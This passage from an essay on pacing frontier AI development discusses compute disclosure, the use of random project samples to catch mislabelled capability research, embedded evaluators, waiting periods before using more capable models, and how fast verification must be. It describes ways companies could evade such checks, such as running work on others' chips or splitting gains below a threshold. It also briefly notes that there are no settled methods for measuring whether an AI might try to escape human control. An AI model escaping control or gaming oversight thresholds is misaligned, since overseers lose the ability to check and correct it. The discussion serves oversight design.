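Compute is easier to verify than risk because chips are physical and every job leaves a record. Still, Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reports.

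The obvious ways to cheat are to run experiments on somebody else's chips and to label capability research as something else. To catch mislabelling, Dean and Larsen propose publishing descriptions of, say, 30 projects labelled as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%. Someone would also have to recognise the project as capability research from its description.

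Honest people may also disagree about whether to label work as safety or capability research. For example, a better method for training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than exempting work that speeds up AI. They say that counting everything a company does would be the simplest and most robust definition, but they prefer a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety research and for customers.

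Compute disclosure would give the earliest warning of any measure here, because a shift of compute towards research would appear in the next report, before that research produced a better model. But the report wouldn't show what the research had achieved.

A limit on the share of compute used for capability research also weakens as total compute grows. If a company's compute quadruples each year, cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces capability research at first, but after about ten months that research uses as much compute as before. In a post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

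### Evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, limits on the speed of development, and "embedded" evaluators who work inside each company. These evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so outsiders could see more than numbers. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators and plans to bring in several organisations.

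Embedded evaluators can examine models before release and notice problems that no standard indicator covers, so they could warn early. METR's assessment of Anthropic tested a similar arrangement with less access than Amodei proposes. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted information, so Anthropic could remove evidence but could not hide that it had. Because the public couldn't see that evidence, it had to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, but evaluators who depend on a company for future access have a reason to soften their criticism. A legal right of access would weaken that reason.

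In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator can check how many chips a computing job used, but can't yet check whether a model is safe enough.

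Under Amodei's speed limit, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The limit's effect depends on how "significantly" is defined and measured. If the threshold were five points on a capability index, a company could release two four-point improvements without waiting. Evaluators could catch this only with a rule that counts small gains together.

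*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will start with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could get longer over time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of such waits.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
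|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume the wait applies to every improvement, however small. Lifland supports embedded evaluators and waiting periods but thinks these delays are too short.

Verification also has to get faster as compute grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause while compute doubles every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later, it would need less than six, because it could use far more compute. These numbers are illustrative. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 85 days from start to publication, which is less than a quarter of the time verifiers would have at the start of Gan's pause, but about half of what they would have two years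 later.
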